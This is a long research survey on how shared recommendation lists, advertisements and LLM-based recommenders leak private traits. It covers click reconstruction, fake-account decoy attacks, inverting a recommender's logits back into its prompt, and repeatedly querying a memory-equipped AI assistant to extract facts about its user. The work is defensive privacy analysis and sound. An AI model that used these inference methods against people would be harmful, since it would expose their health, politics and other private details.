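*Beyond Blackwell* (van Rooyen, 2026) gives a condition under which the inequality still holds for an observer with a restricted set of methods. For any method the observer may use on the processed data, it must also be allowed to process the raw data first and then use that method. Logistic regression on two purchases doesn't meet this condition, because taking the exclusive-or and then running logistic regression is not a logistic regression on the two purchases. If the takeout company could also run the grocer's recommender, the condition would hold and the raw data would again be at least as revealing as the recommendation. Van Rooyen's examples of restrictions are rules such as fairness requirements, and the paper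 leaves limits on computing power to future work.

A recipient with limited experience, like one with limited computing power, can learn more from processed data than from raw data. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, measure how much a learner can extract after seeing a given number of examples. They show that processing can increase this amount, and that it converges to mutual information as examples accumulate, if the truth is among the possibilities the learner considers. Before then, the amount can be negative. In one of their examples, a learner initially believes that two unrelated things tend to match. If each has two possible values, the learner puts the probability of a match at two thirds instead of the true one half, and its forecasts are about 0.085 bits worse than if it had seen nothing. A company with a mistaken stereotype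 about people who receive vegan recommendations would guess worse after seeing a customer's list, and the wrong guess might still harm the customer.

The new firms that Durvasula and colleagues hope to help are the recipients most likely to learn more from a recommendation than from a shopping history. The grocer has already studied many customers and used what it learned to make the list, which is also why the list is useful to a newcomer. A recipient that has more data, or can use a language model of the kind that can infer traits from advertisements, needs the grocer's analysis less and would usually learn more from the raw records.

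### Usable information in privacy research

Since 2020, researchers have used the idea mainly to test whether a method has hidden a protected attribute. In their own test, Xu and colleagues trained neural networks to produce versions of three datasets from which one family of attackers could not predict a sensitive attribute such as race or gender, but other families still could. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced a method for hiding an attribute from every linear predictor, describes similar findings by Elazar and Goldberg, who could often train new attackers to recover information that earlier training was supposed to have removed.

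Ravfogel and colleagues call data *guarded* against a family of models if the usable information about the attribute is below a chosen limit. They proved that the guarantee carries over to a classifier's output when the classifier chooses between two labels, the attribute has two values, and the models can output only two levels of confidence. The proof works because combining two such models gives another of the same kind, which is a special case of van Rooyen's condition. With more labels the guarantee can fail, as in the four-quadrant example, so it may not hold for a shop's recommender, which chooses among thousands of items.

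Mo and colleagues applied the measure to *collaborative learning*, in which phones or hospitals train a shared neural network by sending each other updates, called gradients, instead of their data. They used random forests, which combine many decision trees, to infer private attributes from each layer's gradients. The forests inferred the most from the first layer of the part of the network that makes the final classification, and less from earlier layers. Mo and colleagues suggest that later layers have already done some of the processing an attack needs. The forests' limited ability may not fully explain the result, because each layer's gradient also depends on other layers and on the network's weights, so the layers don't form the simple chain that the inequality requires. They also scaled each network's results to its own maximum, so the results show where each network leaks most but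 can't be used to compare the size of the leak between networks.

An attacker's prior knowledge can matter as much as its models. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, studied hospitals that share numerical summaries of chest X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung. The sensitive attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube, a sign of past treatment. After they applied LEACE, an attacker who saw only the summaries did worse than someone who guessed from the diagnosis alone. That didn't make the summaries safe, because an attacker could still detect who had a tube among patients with the same diagnosis. A recipient who knew the diagnosis would therefore learn something new from the summaries.

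*Predictability as a Fine-Grained Measure for Privacy* (2026) builds this knowledge into its measure. It assumes an attacker has obtained part of a dataset and compares how well the attacker can predict sensitive facts about everyone else before and after seeing an algorithm's output. Privacy researchers more often assume the strongest possible attacker. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (2024) does this, measuring how much an optimal guesser improves on always guessing the most common answer. Usable information better indicates what a particular takeout company could learn today. But someone deciding whether to share a list is often safer assuming the stronger attacker, because the company can keep the list, buy more data and use better models later.

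## How leakage grows with usefulness and with the number of services

Durvasula and colleagues built the linear model in the original proposal to work out how good the new service's recommendations could be. They did not calculate the leakage, but the same equations also give it, as the amount that a recipient who draws every conclusion the data supports would learn from a shared recommendation.

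### A person as a list of numbers

In the model, a person's long list of numbers is a vector θ. A short example with three numbers is θ = (0.5, 0.2, 0.6). The first measures how much a customer dislikes the taste of milk, the second how much they like pasta, and the third how badly dairy upsets their stomach. The third is a health trait that the customer wants to keep private.

The weights that the grocer uses to combine these numbers form a matrix A, with one row for each combination, and a is the number of rows. Suppose this grocer uses two combinations:

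dairy avoidance = 0.5θ₁ + 0.5θ₃ = 0.55

fondness for pasta = θ₂ = 0.2

So Aθ = (0.55, 0.2). Each item in the shop also has two numbers, and the customer's expected rating of an item is its first number times 0.55 plus its second number times 0.2. If the shop stocks every possible mix, the best item for this customer has its two numbers in the same proportion as Aθ. Writing α for that item's numbers and β for the customer's rating of it, the recipient can calculate

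Aθ = βα / ‖α‖²

where ‖α‖² is the sum of the squares of α. Here the best item is about (0.94, 0.34) and the rating is 0.585, which gives back (0.55, 0.2).

Without the rating, the recipient still learns that the person's dairy avoidance is 2.75 times their fondness for pasta. A real shop has a limited range, so one item would show this ratio only roughly, but a longer list would give a closer estimate.

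Recommendation lists alone can reveal a lot when an observer has many of them. *Towards Principled User-side Recommender Systems* (2022) used census records to imitate a talent-search site where each person's page recommends similar people. The site chose whom to recommend by age and capital gains, which it kept hidden. Using only the recommendations, the paper's method recovered the pattern of everyone's hidden numbers, though it might be shifted, rotated or resized. An attacker could correct for this by registering a few accounts with known ages and gains.

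### How much the new service can reuse

Suppose the recipient is a new café that sells pasta and coffee and uses only lactose-free milk. Its customers' orders depend on how much they like pasta and how much they dislike the taste of milk. These two preferences are the b = 2 rows of a second matrix, B.

The *row space* of A, written Row(A), contains every combination that someone could calculate by scaling and adding A's rows. Durvasula and colleagues measure the overlap between two services by

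κ = dim(Row(A) ∩ Row(B)) / b

The numerator is the number of independent combinations in both row spaces. The grocer's and the café's row spaces share only fondness for pasta, so κ is 1/2. Dislike of milk is not in Row(A), because anything calculated from the grocer's two numbers gives θ₁ and θ₃ equal weight.

The café's picture of the customer then splits into two parts:

Bθ = D_T Aθ + D_G ψ

The matrix D_T converts the grocer's numbers into the café's terms, so the café has the first part on the first day. The vector ψ contains the (1−κ)b numbers that the café must learn from each customer's own orders, and D_G converts them into the café's terms. For this customer, the café gets the pasta number from the grocer and has to learn the milk number itself.

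Durvasula and colleagues measure the benefit by *regret*, the total shortfall between the best recommendations a service could have made and the ones it did make. If a service learns each of U customers from scratch over H recommendations, the standard upper bound on its regret is proportional to b√(UH) log(H/U). For a service that knows A and B, the bound is

(1−κ) b√(UH) log(H/U)

At κ = 0.9, the bound on regret is a tenth of what it was. Actual regret may not fall by the same factor, since both formulas are upper limits. A new service also doesn't know A and B, so it has to estimate the translation from its early users, which adds an error term. This error shrinks as the early phase gets longer, but for a phase of fixed length it grows with the number of early users, because the service learns less about each one.

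### What makes a list useful also makes it leak

A private trait can also be written as a weighted sum cᵀθ, where c is a list of weights. For the health trait, c is (0, 0, 1). If c lies in Row(A), the recipient can calculate the trait exactly. It can do this without knowing the grocer's weights if it knows the trait for as many customers as A has rows and their tastes are different enough. It can then solve for the combination that gives the trait and apply it to everyone else.

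Every combination in both row spaces improves the new service's recommendations and also reveals something about the customer. To reduce regret, the service therefore has to learn κb facts about each person. At κ = 1, the list would reveal everything about a customer's tastes that the café could have learned from their orders.

Whether those facts are sensitive depends on the services. Revealing a fondness for pasta is harmless. But if the café used ordinary milk, its customers' orders would depend on whether they avoid dairy rather than on how much they like the taste of milk. Then κ would be 1, and the number that helped the café most would also be the best clue to the customer's health. *On the (Im)possibility of Preserving Utility and Privacy in Personalized Social Recommendations* (2010) studied a similar conflict in systems that suggest social connections.

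The café with lactose-free milk can't calculate the health trait from the grocer's numbers alone, because many pairs of values for θ₁ and θ₃ average 0.55. The model's assumption that the squares of θ add up to at most 1 only narrows the trait to between 0.13 and 0.97. But the café can guess that the trait is above average whenever dairy avoidance is. If θ₁ and θ₃ follow independent bell curves of the same width across customers, dairy avoidance accounts for half of the variation in the health trait, and the guess is right 75% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. θ₁ and θ₃ may instead be correlated, since people who get ill from milk may come to dislike its taste. With a correlation of 0.5, the guess is right 83% of the time.

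### A second service

Now suppose the customer also shares recommendations from an online pharmacy, which depend only on the health trait θ₃ and reveal that it is 0.6. The recipient can then work out that θ₁ = (0.55 − 0.5 × 0.6) / 0.5 = 0.5, so it knows the whole vector. It can now tell how much of the customer's avoidance of dairy is related to health and how much is not.

A list from a coffee shop that uses lactose-free milk would do as much damage as a pharmacy's recommendations, which a customer might hesitate to share. It would reveal θ₁ = 0.5, and the recipient could then calculate θ₃ = (0.55 − 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.6. If θ₁ and θ₃ are independent, the coffee list alone reveals nothing about the customer's health, and the grocery list alone supports a guess that is right 75% of the time. Together they reveal θ₃ exactly. Someone who checked each list separately for sensitive information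 would probably approve both.

The café doesn't need a second list, because it learns θ₁ from the customer's coffee orders. Once it has learned everything it can, it knows a + (1−κ)b independent combinations, which is 3 in this example, enough to describe the whole person. This total is larger when κ is smaller. If both services use 20 combinations, the recipient ends up with 22 at κ = 0.9 and 38 at κ = 0.1. A list that helps the recipient very little at the start can therefore add more to what it eventually knows than a more helpful list would.

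Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Knowledge Transfer*, define a measure of what two services' data reveal together beyond the sum of what each reveals alone:

ΔI = I(Y; X₁, X₂) − [I(Y; X₁) + I(Y; X₂)]

X₁ and X₂ are a person's records on the two services, and Y is the prediction a recommender makes. If Y is instead a private trait, ΔI is positive for the grocery and coffee data. It can also be negative, when the two sets of records reveal mostly the same information. Zhao and colleagues use ΔI to study fairness. They point out that rural users may make little use of delivery and ride-hailing services, and so gain less than city dwellers when services combine data. By the same reasoning, people who use many services could lose more privacy when their data is combined.

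Durvasula and colleagues also describe a version of their system that has no source service and makes recommendations on many services at once. They simulated 50 users and 30 services. Six numbers determined each user's tastes on every service, and each service depended on three combinations of those numbers. Two services are therefore generally enough to work out all six numbers and predict what the user will like on the other 28. The paper's example is a group of food delivery apps, but if one of the 30 services were a pharmacy, the same six numbers would predict the customer's choices there too.

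### Successive lists from the same service

The chain rule of information theory adds up what an observer learns from successive lists Y₁, Y₂ and Y₃:

I(S; Y₁,Y₂,Y₃) = I(S;Y₁) + I(S;Y₂|Y₁) + I(S;Y₃|Y₁,Y₂)

Each term is the information that a new list adds for someone who already has the earlier ones. No term can be negative, so the total never falls as lists are added. By the data-processing inequality, the total can't exceed the information in all the raw data behind the lists, including any side information.

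The total can approach this ceiling quickly, as with the grocer who recommends oat milk or cheese and swaps the two for a random 10% of customers. Suppose a customer's basket stays the same for three weeks and the grocer randomly decides again each week whether to swap.

| What the observer sees | Information about lactose intolerance | Added by the latest list | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
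| One list | 0.242 bits | 0.242 bits | 78% |
| Two lists | 0.308 bits | 0.066 bits | 78% |
| Three lists | 0.354 bits | 0.046 bits | 83% |
| The basket | 0.397 bits | | 85% |

Three lists contain about 89% of the information in the basket, so most of the protection that the random swaps provided is gone. The grocer could prevent this by deciding once whether to swap and repeating the same recommendation every week. In practice baskets also change, so the raw data grow and the maximum that can leak increases.

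*On the User Behavior Leakage from Recommender System Exposure* (2022) notes that *exposure data*, the log of items a system has shown someone, clicked or not, is much larger than the record of clicks. Someone who shares a feed every day for a year gives the recipient many chances to refine a guess about them.

An old service may keep a user's records after the user moves to a new one. Buhayh, Canel and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem*, treat whether a profile moves with the user separately from whether the old service keeps a copy. Under European Union data protection law, a request to transfer data does not automatically make the old service delete it. Their simulations measured how these rules affect the usefulness of recommendations to users and the income of the people who supply the items, measured by clicks, but not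 how they affect privacy.

### What the experiments measured

In the original proposal's simulation of 500 users, κ was 0.9 and both services used 20 combinations. The new service chose among 40 options each time, making 2,000 recommendations to its early users and then 6,000 to everyone. Durvasula and colleagues measured only regret.

The simulation's design still allows an estimate of the leakage. Each artificial user consisted of 22 random numbers, and the recommendation and its score gave the new service 20 combinations of them. If a trait were a weighted sum of the 22 numbers with random weights, the new service could predict 20/22, or 91%, of its variation on average. It could correctly tell whether someone was above or below average about nine times in ten. Describing a real person would take far more than 22 numbers, so a randomly chosen trait would leak much less. But the traits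 people worry about, such as illness or pregnancy, often affect what they buy, so they may leak more than a randomly chosen trait.

In *Parameter-Efficient Transfer from Sequential Behaviors for User Modeling and Recommendation*, Yuan, He and colleagues (2020) tested cross-service recommendation on real people's data from two services of the Chinese company Tencent. They trained a neural network on what people had read and watched in the QQ Browser, then adapted it to recommend items to the same people on Kandian, a content feed where they were new. When ranking 100 items, the network put the right one in the top five 34.9% of the time, compared with 30.4% for a network without the browser training.

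They then used the same kind of network to predict personal traits from the browser history. The *majority baseline* is the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer.

| Trait | Accuracy | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 90.6% | 72.5% |
| Age, in ten-year brackets | 71.4% | 39.2% |
| Life status, such as single, married or parenting | 61.5% | 44.6% |

*User-specific Adaptive Fine-tuning for Cross-domain Recommendations* (2021) predicted the same three traits with a modified network. These results are based on viewing histories, and a list of recommendations might reveal less. They also show that a company with a system for transferring users' tastes between services needs little more than labelled examples to predict traits. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a teenager's video viewing could show whether they have depression, and present this as a way to alert parents.

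In *PrivNet*, Hu and Yang (2020) measured leakage from what one recommender passes to another. A network trained on ratings of older films on the site MovieLens passed numerical summaries of each user to a network that recommended newer films. An attacker who knew the gender and age group of some users used these summaries to predict those of the rest, and was right about gender 75.6% of the time and about age group (one of three) 65.3% of the time. After Hu and Yang trained the first network to resist the attack, accuracy fell to 72.5% for gender and 57.9% for age group.

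Hu and Yang do not report how often an attacker would be right by always guessing the most common group, which makes the attack look stronger than it was. About 72% of users in the MovieLens dataset of this size are men, and about 57% are under 35. The original attack therefore beat this baseline by about four percentage points for gender and eight for age, and the protected system leaked almost nothing by this measure. The test also used only one site and divided its films by release date. Two separate companies would probably know more different things about a person.

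Other studies examined whether an attacker could recover the data behind the shared numbers. *Federated Graph Learning for Cross-Domain Recommendation* (2024) warns that a receiving service could try to reconstruct people's ratings on the other service, and adds noise to make this harder. *FedPCL-CDR* (2024) tested the effect of such noise by simulating an attacker who intercepts the numbers and tries to rebuild each user's original summary. Reducing the noise improved both the recommendations and the attacker's results, but beyond a certain point it made little further difference to the recommendations. *FedCRF* (2026), which shares numerical summaries of items and keeps users' records on their own devices, reports that an attacker could recover very little about who had interacted with what, though the attack worked better on some pairs of product categories than on others.

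Beková and Alves (2026), in *Encoded but Exposed*, found a similar trade-off within a single service. They removed names and other identifying details from film descriptions before a language model turned the descriptions into numbers. This made it harder for an attacker to identify the films, but also made predictions of people's ratings less accurate.

The closest recent match to the grocery and takeout example is a test by Samra, Sukhorukov and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Domain Sequential Recommendation with Representation-Level User Transfer*. They used records from a music streaming service, Zvuk, to improve recommendations at an online shop, MegaMarket, for about 48,000 people who used both. The shop received only a numerical summary of each person's listening. During training, the shop sent back corrections that made the summaries better at predicting purchases. In the linear model,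 this would amount to changing A to increase its overlap with B. Recommendations improved, even for shoppers with no listening history. Samra and colleagues measured accuracy and how much of the catalogue the system recommended, but not what the shop could infer about a person from their music.

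## Reconstructing a person's history from the items shown to them

A recommender uses a person's past clicks to choose what to show them next. In *On the User Behavior Leakage from Recommender System Exposure*, Xin, Yang and colleagues trained a neural network to do the reverse, guessing what someone had clicked from the items the service showed them afterwards. They thought the risk was worth testing because companies tend to guard records of displayed items less carefully than clicks, and departments may share those records when they work together on recommendations.

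### Guessing five clicks from ten items

To train the network, an attacker needs data on both the clicks of other users of the same service and the items shown to them. Each training example pairs five consecutive clicks with the next ten items the service showed the same person. The attacker doesn't need to know how the recommender works, or which of the ten items the person clicked.

The network gives every item in the catalogue a list of 128 numbers, which it adjusts during training, and combines the numbers for the ten shown items into a single summary. Averaging them worked about as well as more complicated methods. The network then guesses the person's clicks from the summary. In one version, it scores every item in the catalogue once and picks those with the highest scores. In the more successful versions, it guesses one click at a time, starting with the most recent, and takes each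 guess into account when making the next.

Xin and colleagues used two public datasets. One comes from Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, and covers 7,963 users and 64,573 answers. The other, MIND, comes from the logs of a news website and covers 94,057 users and 34,376 articles. For each dataset, they trained the network on 80% of the users and used another 10% to choose settings. They then tested how well it could infer the clicks of the remaining 10%, whose data they had not used in either earlier step.

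The main measure was recall, the share of a person's five real clicks that appear among the guesses. The best recall@10 was 23.6% on Zhihu and 87.7% on MIND. For this measure, the network makes ten guesses for each of the five clicks, or up to 50 in total.

| Guesses allowed | Zhihu, best result | Zhihu, random guesses | MIND, best result | MIND, random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 14.5% | 0.04% | 58.6% | 0.07% |
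| 50 | 23.6% | 0.08% | 87.7% | 0.15% |
| 100 | 37.5% | 0.15% | 98.4% | 0.29% |

With 50 guesses, the network found on average 1.2 of the five clicks on Zhihu and 4.4 on MIND. If all 50 guesses were different, only about 2% of them were right on Zhihu and 9% on MIND. Xin and colleagues' claim that more than 20% of user privacy can be "exactly inferred" on Zhihu is too strong, because the attacker can't tell which of the 50 guesses are right. Still, an attacker could learn a lot from a 9% chance if few people read the article. If one reader in 1,000 opens a story about living with a particular illness, an attacker who can raise that to 9% for one named reader has learned something the reader might well want to hide.

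### How much of this is popularity?

Random guessing is a very weak baseline. A better one would ignore the recommendations and guess the 50 most-clicked items for everybody. Xin and colleagues compared versions of their own network with one another, but they didn't compare the attack with guesses based on popularity alone. They did use popularity to choose replacement items in a defence, and they listed popularity bias as future work.

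The omission matters most for news, where a few stories attract much of the traffic. Suppose 50 stories receive 80% of all clicks. An attacker who guessed those 50 for every reader would have a recall of 80% without seeing anyone's recommendations. If a trained network then reached 87.7%, the recommendations would have added only 7.7 percentage points.

Popularity may have played a large part in the results on MIND. With 100 guesses, the network found 98.4% of clicks among more than 34,000 articles, which is more plausible from ten headlines if readers mostly clicked the same stories. Shortening the list also had little effect on MIND. When one version of the network saw five articles instead of ten, its recall fell only from 81.2% to 76.7%, while the same change on Zhihu cut recall from 22.9% to 13.4%.

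The evidence that the list itself reveals a person's history is therefore stronger for Zhihu, although recall there was much lower. Xin and colleagues tested a defence that replaces some of the shown items with random ones. Replacing a fifth of the items on Zhihu reduced the attack's success by about 40%. This defence would not have affected an attacker who always guessed popular answers, so the drop suggests that the attack was using the list. Part of the drop may have occurred because the altered lists were unlike any the network had trained on.

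*When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), an audit of a different news recommender, had a list of what the service recommended to the same reader on the same day for 11,440 clicks. Those lists included 11.29% of the clicked articles. Lists of the articles that the service recommended most often to other readers that day included almost as many, 9.52%. The audit only checked whether clicked articles appeared on a list, so its figures can't be used to correct the 87.7%, but they suggest that a comparison with popular items could change that result a good deal.

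Researchers have found the same problem in attacks on other machine-learning models. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (2022) tested attacks that query a model to work out a missing fact about someone. In three of the four settings, always guessing the most common value beat three of the published attacks. The strongest attack was about as accurate as guessing from the person's other details without access to the model.

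The Zhihu and MIND data and the attack code are public, so the missing comparison would not take much work to run. Until someone runs it, the MIND figure is best read as how much an attacker could learn from a list combined with many other people's clicks. It doesn't show how much of that came from the list.

Xin and colleagues may also have underestimated the leak. On Zhihu, the version whose recall was 22.9% with ten shown items had a recall of only 17.9% with twenty. Twenty items can't contain less information than the first ten of them, so the network wasn't using all the information available, and a better one might recover more of the person's history.

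### What a recipient would need

To run this attack, a takeout company that received ten grocery recommendations from one customer would also need the grocery recommendations and purchases of thousands of other people. On Zhihu, the smaller of the two datasets, the training group was about 6,400 people. The data would have to be fairly recent, because the network can only guess items that were in its training data, and the available news stories and products change.

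A determined company could put such a dataset together by paying volunteers to share both kinds of data, or it might belong to the same corporate group as the source service. Some customers might also share their purchase history along with their recommendations for convenience, and the company could then use their records to interpret the recommendations of more careful customers who shared only those.

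*OtherTube* (2022) describes a browser extension that collects the videos YouTube recommends to a person and shows them to strangers over the following days. The paper argues that the extension doesn't need to monitor watch history, which people might regard as private, because recommended videos "do not constitute an interaction trace". The strangers who see the videos have little data for training an attack. Whoever runs such an extension could attack more easily, since they hold everyone's lists and would only have to persuade some users to share their histories. Lists also reach outsiders when people post them on social media, as Zhang and Liu (2026) point out in *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists*, a study of how well such lists reveal traits like gender.

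### Planting a decoy

An attacker who has no histories to train on can instead use fake accounts to change what the recommender shows, as Hidano, Murakami and colleagues (2020) did in *Exposing Private User Behaviors of Collaborative Filtering via Model Inversion Techniques*. Their attack recovers behaviour from before it began. Earlier work by Calandrino and colleagues used changes in a recommender's public output to infer what people did after the attacker started watching.

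The attack works on matrix factorisation, which estimates a person's rating of an item by combining the person's numbers with the item's. The attacker chooses a sensitive item, such as a hospital on a site that recommends places to visit, and a few harmless decoys that the site rarely recommends, such as a bus line. Suppose a person who has been to the hospital has the numbers (1, 0), the hospital has (0.9, 0) and the bus line has (0, 0.8). The person's estimated rating for the bus line is 1 × 0 + 0 × 0.8 = 0, so the site doesn't recommend it. The attacker then opens accounts whose ratings make the bus line look similar to the hospital. When the site next updates its model, the bus line's numbers might become (0.8, 0.1). The person's estimated rating is now 0.8, and the bus line appears among their recommendations. Someone who sees it there can infer that the person has been to the hospital.

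To choose the fake ratings, Hidano and colleagues make the following quantity as small as possible:

Σₓ Σᵧ ‖Vₓ − V*ᵧ‖² + Σₓ ‖Vₓ − V*ₓ‖² + μ‖V* − V‖²

V is the items' numbers before the fake accounts join, and V* is the numbers afterwards. x runs over the sensitive items and y over the decoys. The first sum pulls the decoys' numbers towards those of the sensitive items. The next keeps the sensitive items' numbers where they were, because otherwise all the numbers could shrink towards zero and the site would not recommend the decoys to anyone. The last term limits how much everything else changes, which makes the fake accounts harder to spot, and μ sets how much weight the attacker gives this term.

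The attacker needs to know the items' numbers, or to estimate them from public ratings or "customers who bought this also bought" lists. They don't need anyone's private ratings, because the method fills in the rest of the table with invented users. They also need to see the harmless part of the target's recommendations, which the sharing proposal gives to recipients. Removing embarrassing items before sharing, as OtherTube lets people do, would not help, because the attack uses harmless items, such as a bus line, that nobody would think to remove.

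Hidano and colleagues simulated the attack on two recommenders. One used Foursquare records of visits to places in Manhattan and gave five recommendations to each of 1,722 users. The sensitive item was a hospital that 18 of them had visited, and the decoys were a restaurant, a music venue and a bus line. The other used MovieLens film ratings and gave ten recommendations to each of 814 users. The sensitive item was a film about adultery that 20 of them had given five stars, and the decoys were five other films. The number of fake accounts was 5% of the number of real users, or 86 for the places and 41 for the films.

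| | People the attack flagged who had the sensitive item in their history | Share of all such people it found | Chance that a randomly chosen user had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital visit | 100% | 50% | 1.05% |
| Film about adultery | 74.6% | 23.5% | 2.46% |

In these figures, the attacker draws a conclusion only when every decoy appears in a person's list. Requiring fewer decoys finds more people but produces more mistakes. The last column is a fairer comparison than random guessing was in the click experiments, because popularity can't help the attacker here. Without the lists, an attacker would have to assign everyone the same 1% or 2% chance. The samples are small, though, as the attack found about nine hospital visitors and five fans of the film.

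A program trained to recognise unusual ratings caught all the fake accounts when the attacker made no effort to hide them. When the attacker put more weight on hiding them (μ), the program caught 42.5% of the fake Foursquare accounts, and the attack was right for 70.8% of the people it flagged and found 23.3% of the hospital visitors. On MovieLens, after a similar adjustment, the program still caught about 72% of the fakes, and the attack was right less than half the time.

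Scale is another obstacle. If the attack always needed fake accounts equal to 5% of real ones, targeting a service with ten million customers would take half a million. Hidano and colleagues didn't test a service of that size, and a takeout company would run a considerable legal risk by trying the attack on a grocer. But 86 fake accounts is not many for a criminal group interested in one sensitive item on a small site.

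This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, because the hospital visit was always in the raw data and the fake accounts only change how clearly the recommendations reflect it. Even if a service's lists are vague when someone checks them, they may reveal more later, because other people can influence what goes into them.

### When the history sits in a prompt

Some newer recommenders are built on large language models. The service writes a prompt that contains an instruction and the person's raw data (their age, gender, and the titles of things they liked or disliked), then asks whether they would enjoy a particular film. To answer, the model calculates a score, called a logit, for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, and these scores determine how likely each one is to come next. The user sees only the answer, such as "Yes", but everything in the prompt affects the full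 set of scores.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Risks of LLM-Empowered Recommender Systems*, tried to rebuild the prompt from the recommender's scores. They built 1.5 million artificial prompts about films and 1.5 million about books from public ratings that the recommenders had not trained on. They ran these through the target recommender, recorded its scores and trained a second, smaller language model to turn scores back into text. For each new set of scores, this model proposes several possible prompts. The attacker runs these through the recommender and keeps the one whose scores best match the originals.

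The targets were two published designs. TallRec gives the language model only text, while CoLLM also feeds it numbers from a conventional collaborative-filtering system.

| Recommender and subject | Titles recovered | Age and gender both right |
|---|---|---|
| TallRec, films | 64.7% | 87.0% |
| TallRec, books | 34.6% | 83.4% |
| CoLLM, films | 51.3% | 50.1% |
| CoLLM, books | 26.1% | 28.3% |

Book titles were harder to recover than film titles, partly because they are longer and partly because 17% of those in the test had never appeared in the attacker's training data, compared with 4% of film titles. A version of the attack trained on general instructions instead of films and books recovered almost no titles. Accuracy also fell by 20% to 24%, depending on the measure, as the history in the prompt grew from three titles to eleven.

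Popularity is a less likely explanation here than it was for news clicks. The attack reconstructs one prompt of roughly the right length instead of making 50 attempts, and a handful of famous films would match few of the titles in most people's prompts. The ages and genders are stronger evidence. Book ratings rarely include them, and Wang and colleagues filled in missing ones at random when they built their prompts. A random age between 18 and 65 and a random gender have no connection with the person's books, and a blind guess would get both right about one time in 96. If the test prompts also contained random details, the 83% for TallRec's book recommendations could only have come from the scores.

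A language model's scores contain traces of the whole prompt, whether or not the recommender makes good use of it. Wang and colleagues deliberately spoiled TallRec's training with random prompts, which made it much worse at telling films people would like from ones they wouldn't. The attack still recovered 62.5% of the titles, compared with 64.7% before. In the linear model of groceries and restaurants, by contrast, the combinations that made a list useful were also the ones that leaked.

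A customer who shares their recommendations passes on titles, perhaps in order and perhaps with a single rating for each, but not these scores. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Recommender Systems* (2021) also assumes that an outsider sees only the recommended items. Wang and colleagues used the scores because they consider short answers such as "Yes" a poor basis for rebuilding prompts. Their attack is a more serious concern for a service that rents a language model from another company, since the scores may travel between the two and Wang and colleagues assume that someone could intercept them. It also matters if two companies agree to share a model's full output as "recommendations", because this would be close to sharing the prompt.

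### Asking more than once

AI assistants that remember their users leak information about them even to attackers who see no scores. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, consider an assistant that deals with other companies on a user's behalf. The attacker is one of those companies, which can't see the assistant's memory and makes only ordinary requests.

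The attacker looks for choices that its request left to the assistant. Suppose the attacker is a company that asks for a restaurant suggestion without mentioning diet, and the assistant proposes vegetarian places. The attacker guesses that the user is vegetarian and repeats the request to see whether the assistant makes the same choice. It then asks the assistant to arrange catering, again without mentioning diet. A second vegetarian choice would support the guess, while a menu full of meat would count against it. The attacker keeps only the guesses that later choices support and none contradict.

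Li and colleagues tested this on about 16,000 interactions from four benchmarks, using three different memory systems for the assistant. They scored the recovered facts from 0 to 1, where a high score requires finding most of the hidden facts and making few false claims. Their attack scored 0.619, and the best of seven existing attacks scored 0.100.

Most of this came from follow-up requests. On a balanced subset of the tests, the text of the first response alone gave a score of 0.003. Adding what the attacker knew about the task and the assistant's tools raised it to 0.153. With about 15 follow-up requests in a fixed order, the score was 0.281, and when the attacker chose the same number based on earlier answers, it was 0.651.

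These scores can't be compared directly with the recall figures for Zhihu or TallRec because each experiment counts something different. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) identifies the lack of shared benchmarks and standard attacks as a general weakness of privacy research on language-model recommenders. The tests also used benchmark users rather than real customers, and the attacker knew from the task which kinds of fact, such as diet, might affect a choice.

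The difference between one response and many matters for how people should share recommendations. A saved list gives the recipient one set of recommendations, for situations it did not choose. Durvasula and colleagues suggested a direct connection between services. If that connection let the recipient request recommendations for situations it chose, the recipient could test guesses about a customer much as the attacker did in these experiments.

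Such an attacker may need only a few requests. Li and colleagues also tested their attack on commercial memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0, using 20 invented facts that each service had demonstrably stored. With at most three requests per fact, their attack scored 0.500 on average, compared with 0.180 for the best alternative.

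## Inferring personal traits from recommendations and advertisements

A company can guess someone's age or politics directly from the items a service chose to show them, without working out what they clicked on. In one sentence of a footnote, Durvasula and colleagues call advertisements a fairly complete profile of a person, but also "a privacy filter" because they leave out much of the sensitive data behind them. Both descriptions could be right if advertisements reveal some traits and hide others.

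### Two years of Facebook advertisements

Advertisements can reflect the person who sees them. *Adscape* (Barford, Canadi and colleagues, 2014) used a program to visit many websites under different browsing profiles and collected over 175,000 different advertisements. Many did not depend on the profile, but the targeted ones generally matched it. *An Empirical Study of Mobile Ad Targeting* (2015) simulated phone users who each had a few apps, then recorded the advertisements they were shown in a flashlight app. Of 199 advertisements, 77 could each be used to identify the simulated user who saw it with over 90% certainty. That count may be too high, because an advertisement that appears only once will seem to predict its viewer perfectly even if it was shown by chance.

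*When Ads Become Profiles* (Chen, Tag and colleagues, 2025) used data from 891 real people who had volunteered for the Australian Ad Observatory, a citizen science project. They had installed a browser extension that recorded the advertisements Facebook showed them between 2021 and 2023, and had answered a questionnaire about themselves. They saw 435,314 advertisements over 63,864 sessions, with a new session beginning whenever more than 389 seconds passed between advertisements. The average session contained about seven advertisements, and the average person saw about 490.

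The attacker in this study is the maker of an innocent-looking browser extension, such as an ad blocker, that copies advertisements from the page. Under the sharing proposal, a recipient would get the same material with the person's permission. The attack needs no data about other people, unlike the attacks that reconstruct clicks. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, an off-the-shelf language model, made all the guesses without training for the task.

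The attack has three stages. In the first, the model uses the picture and text of each advertisement to write a caption, a few labels for tone and style, the product categories, and the brands and places mentioned. Human checkers accepted 99 of 100 captions. One rejected caption described a woman in a home battery advertisement as holding a cleaning cloth that wasn't there.

In the second stage, the model reads the descriptions from one session and guesses the viewer's gender, age bracket, income bracket, education, employment and preferred party. It also writes a short explanation of the clues it used. In the third stage, it reads all the explanations for one person and makes a final guess about each trait. Because the explanations are short, the model can cover two years of advertisements at once.

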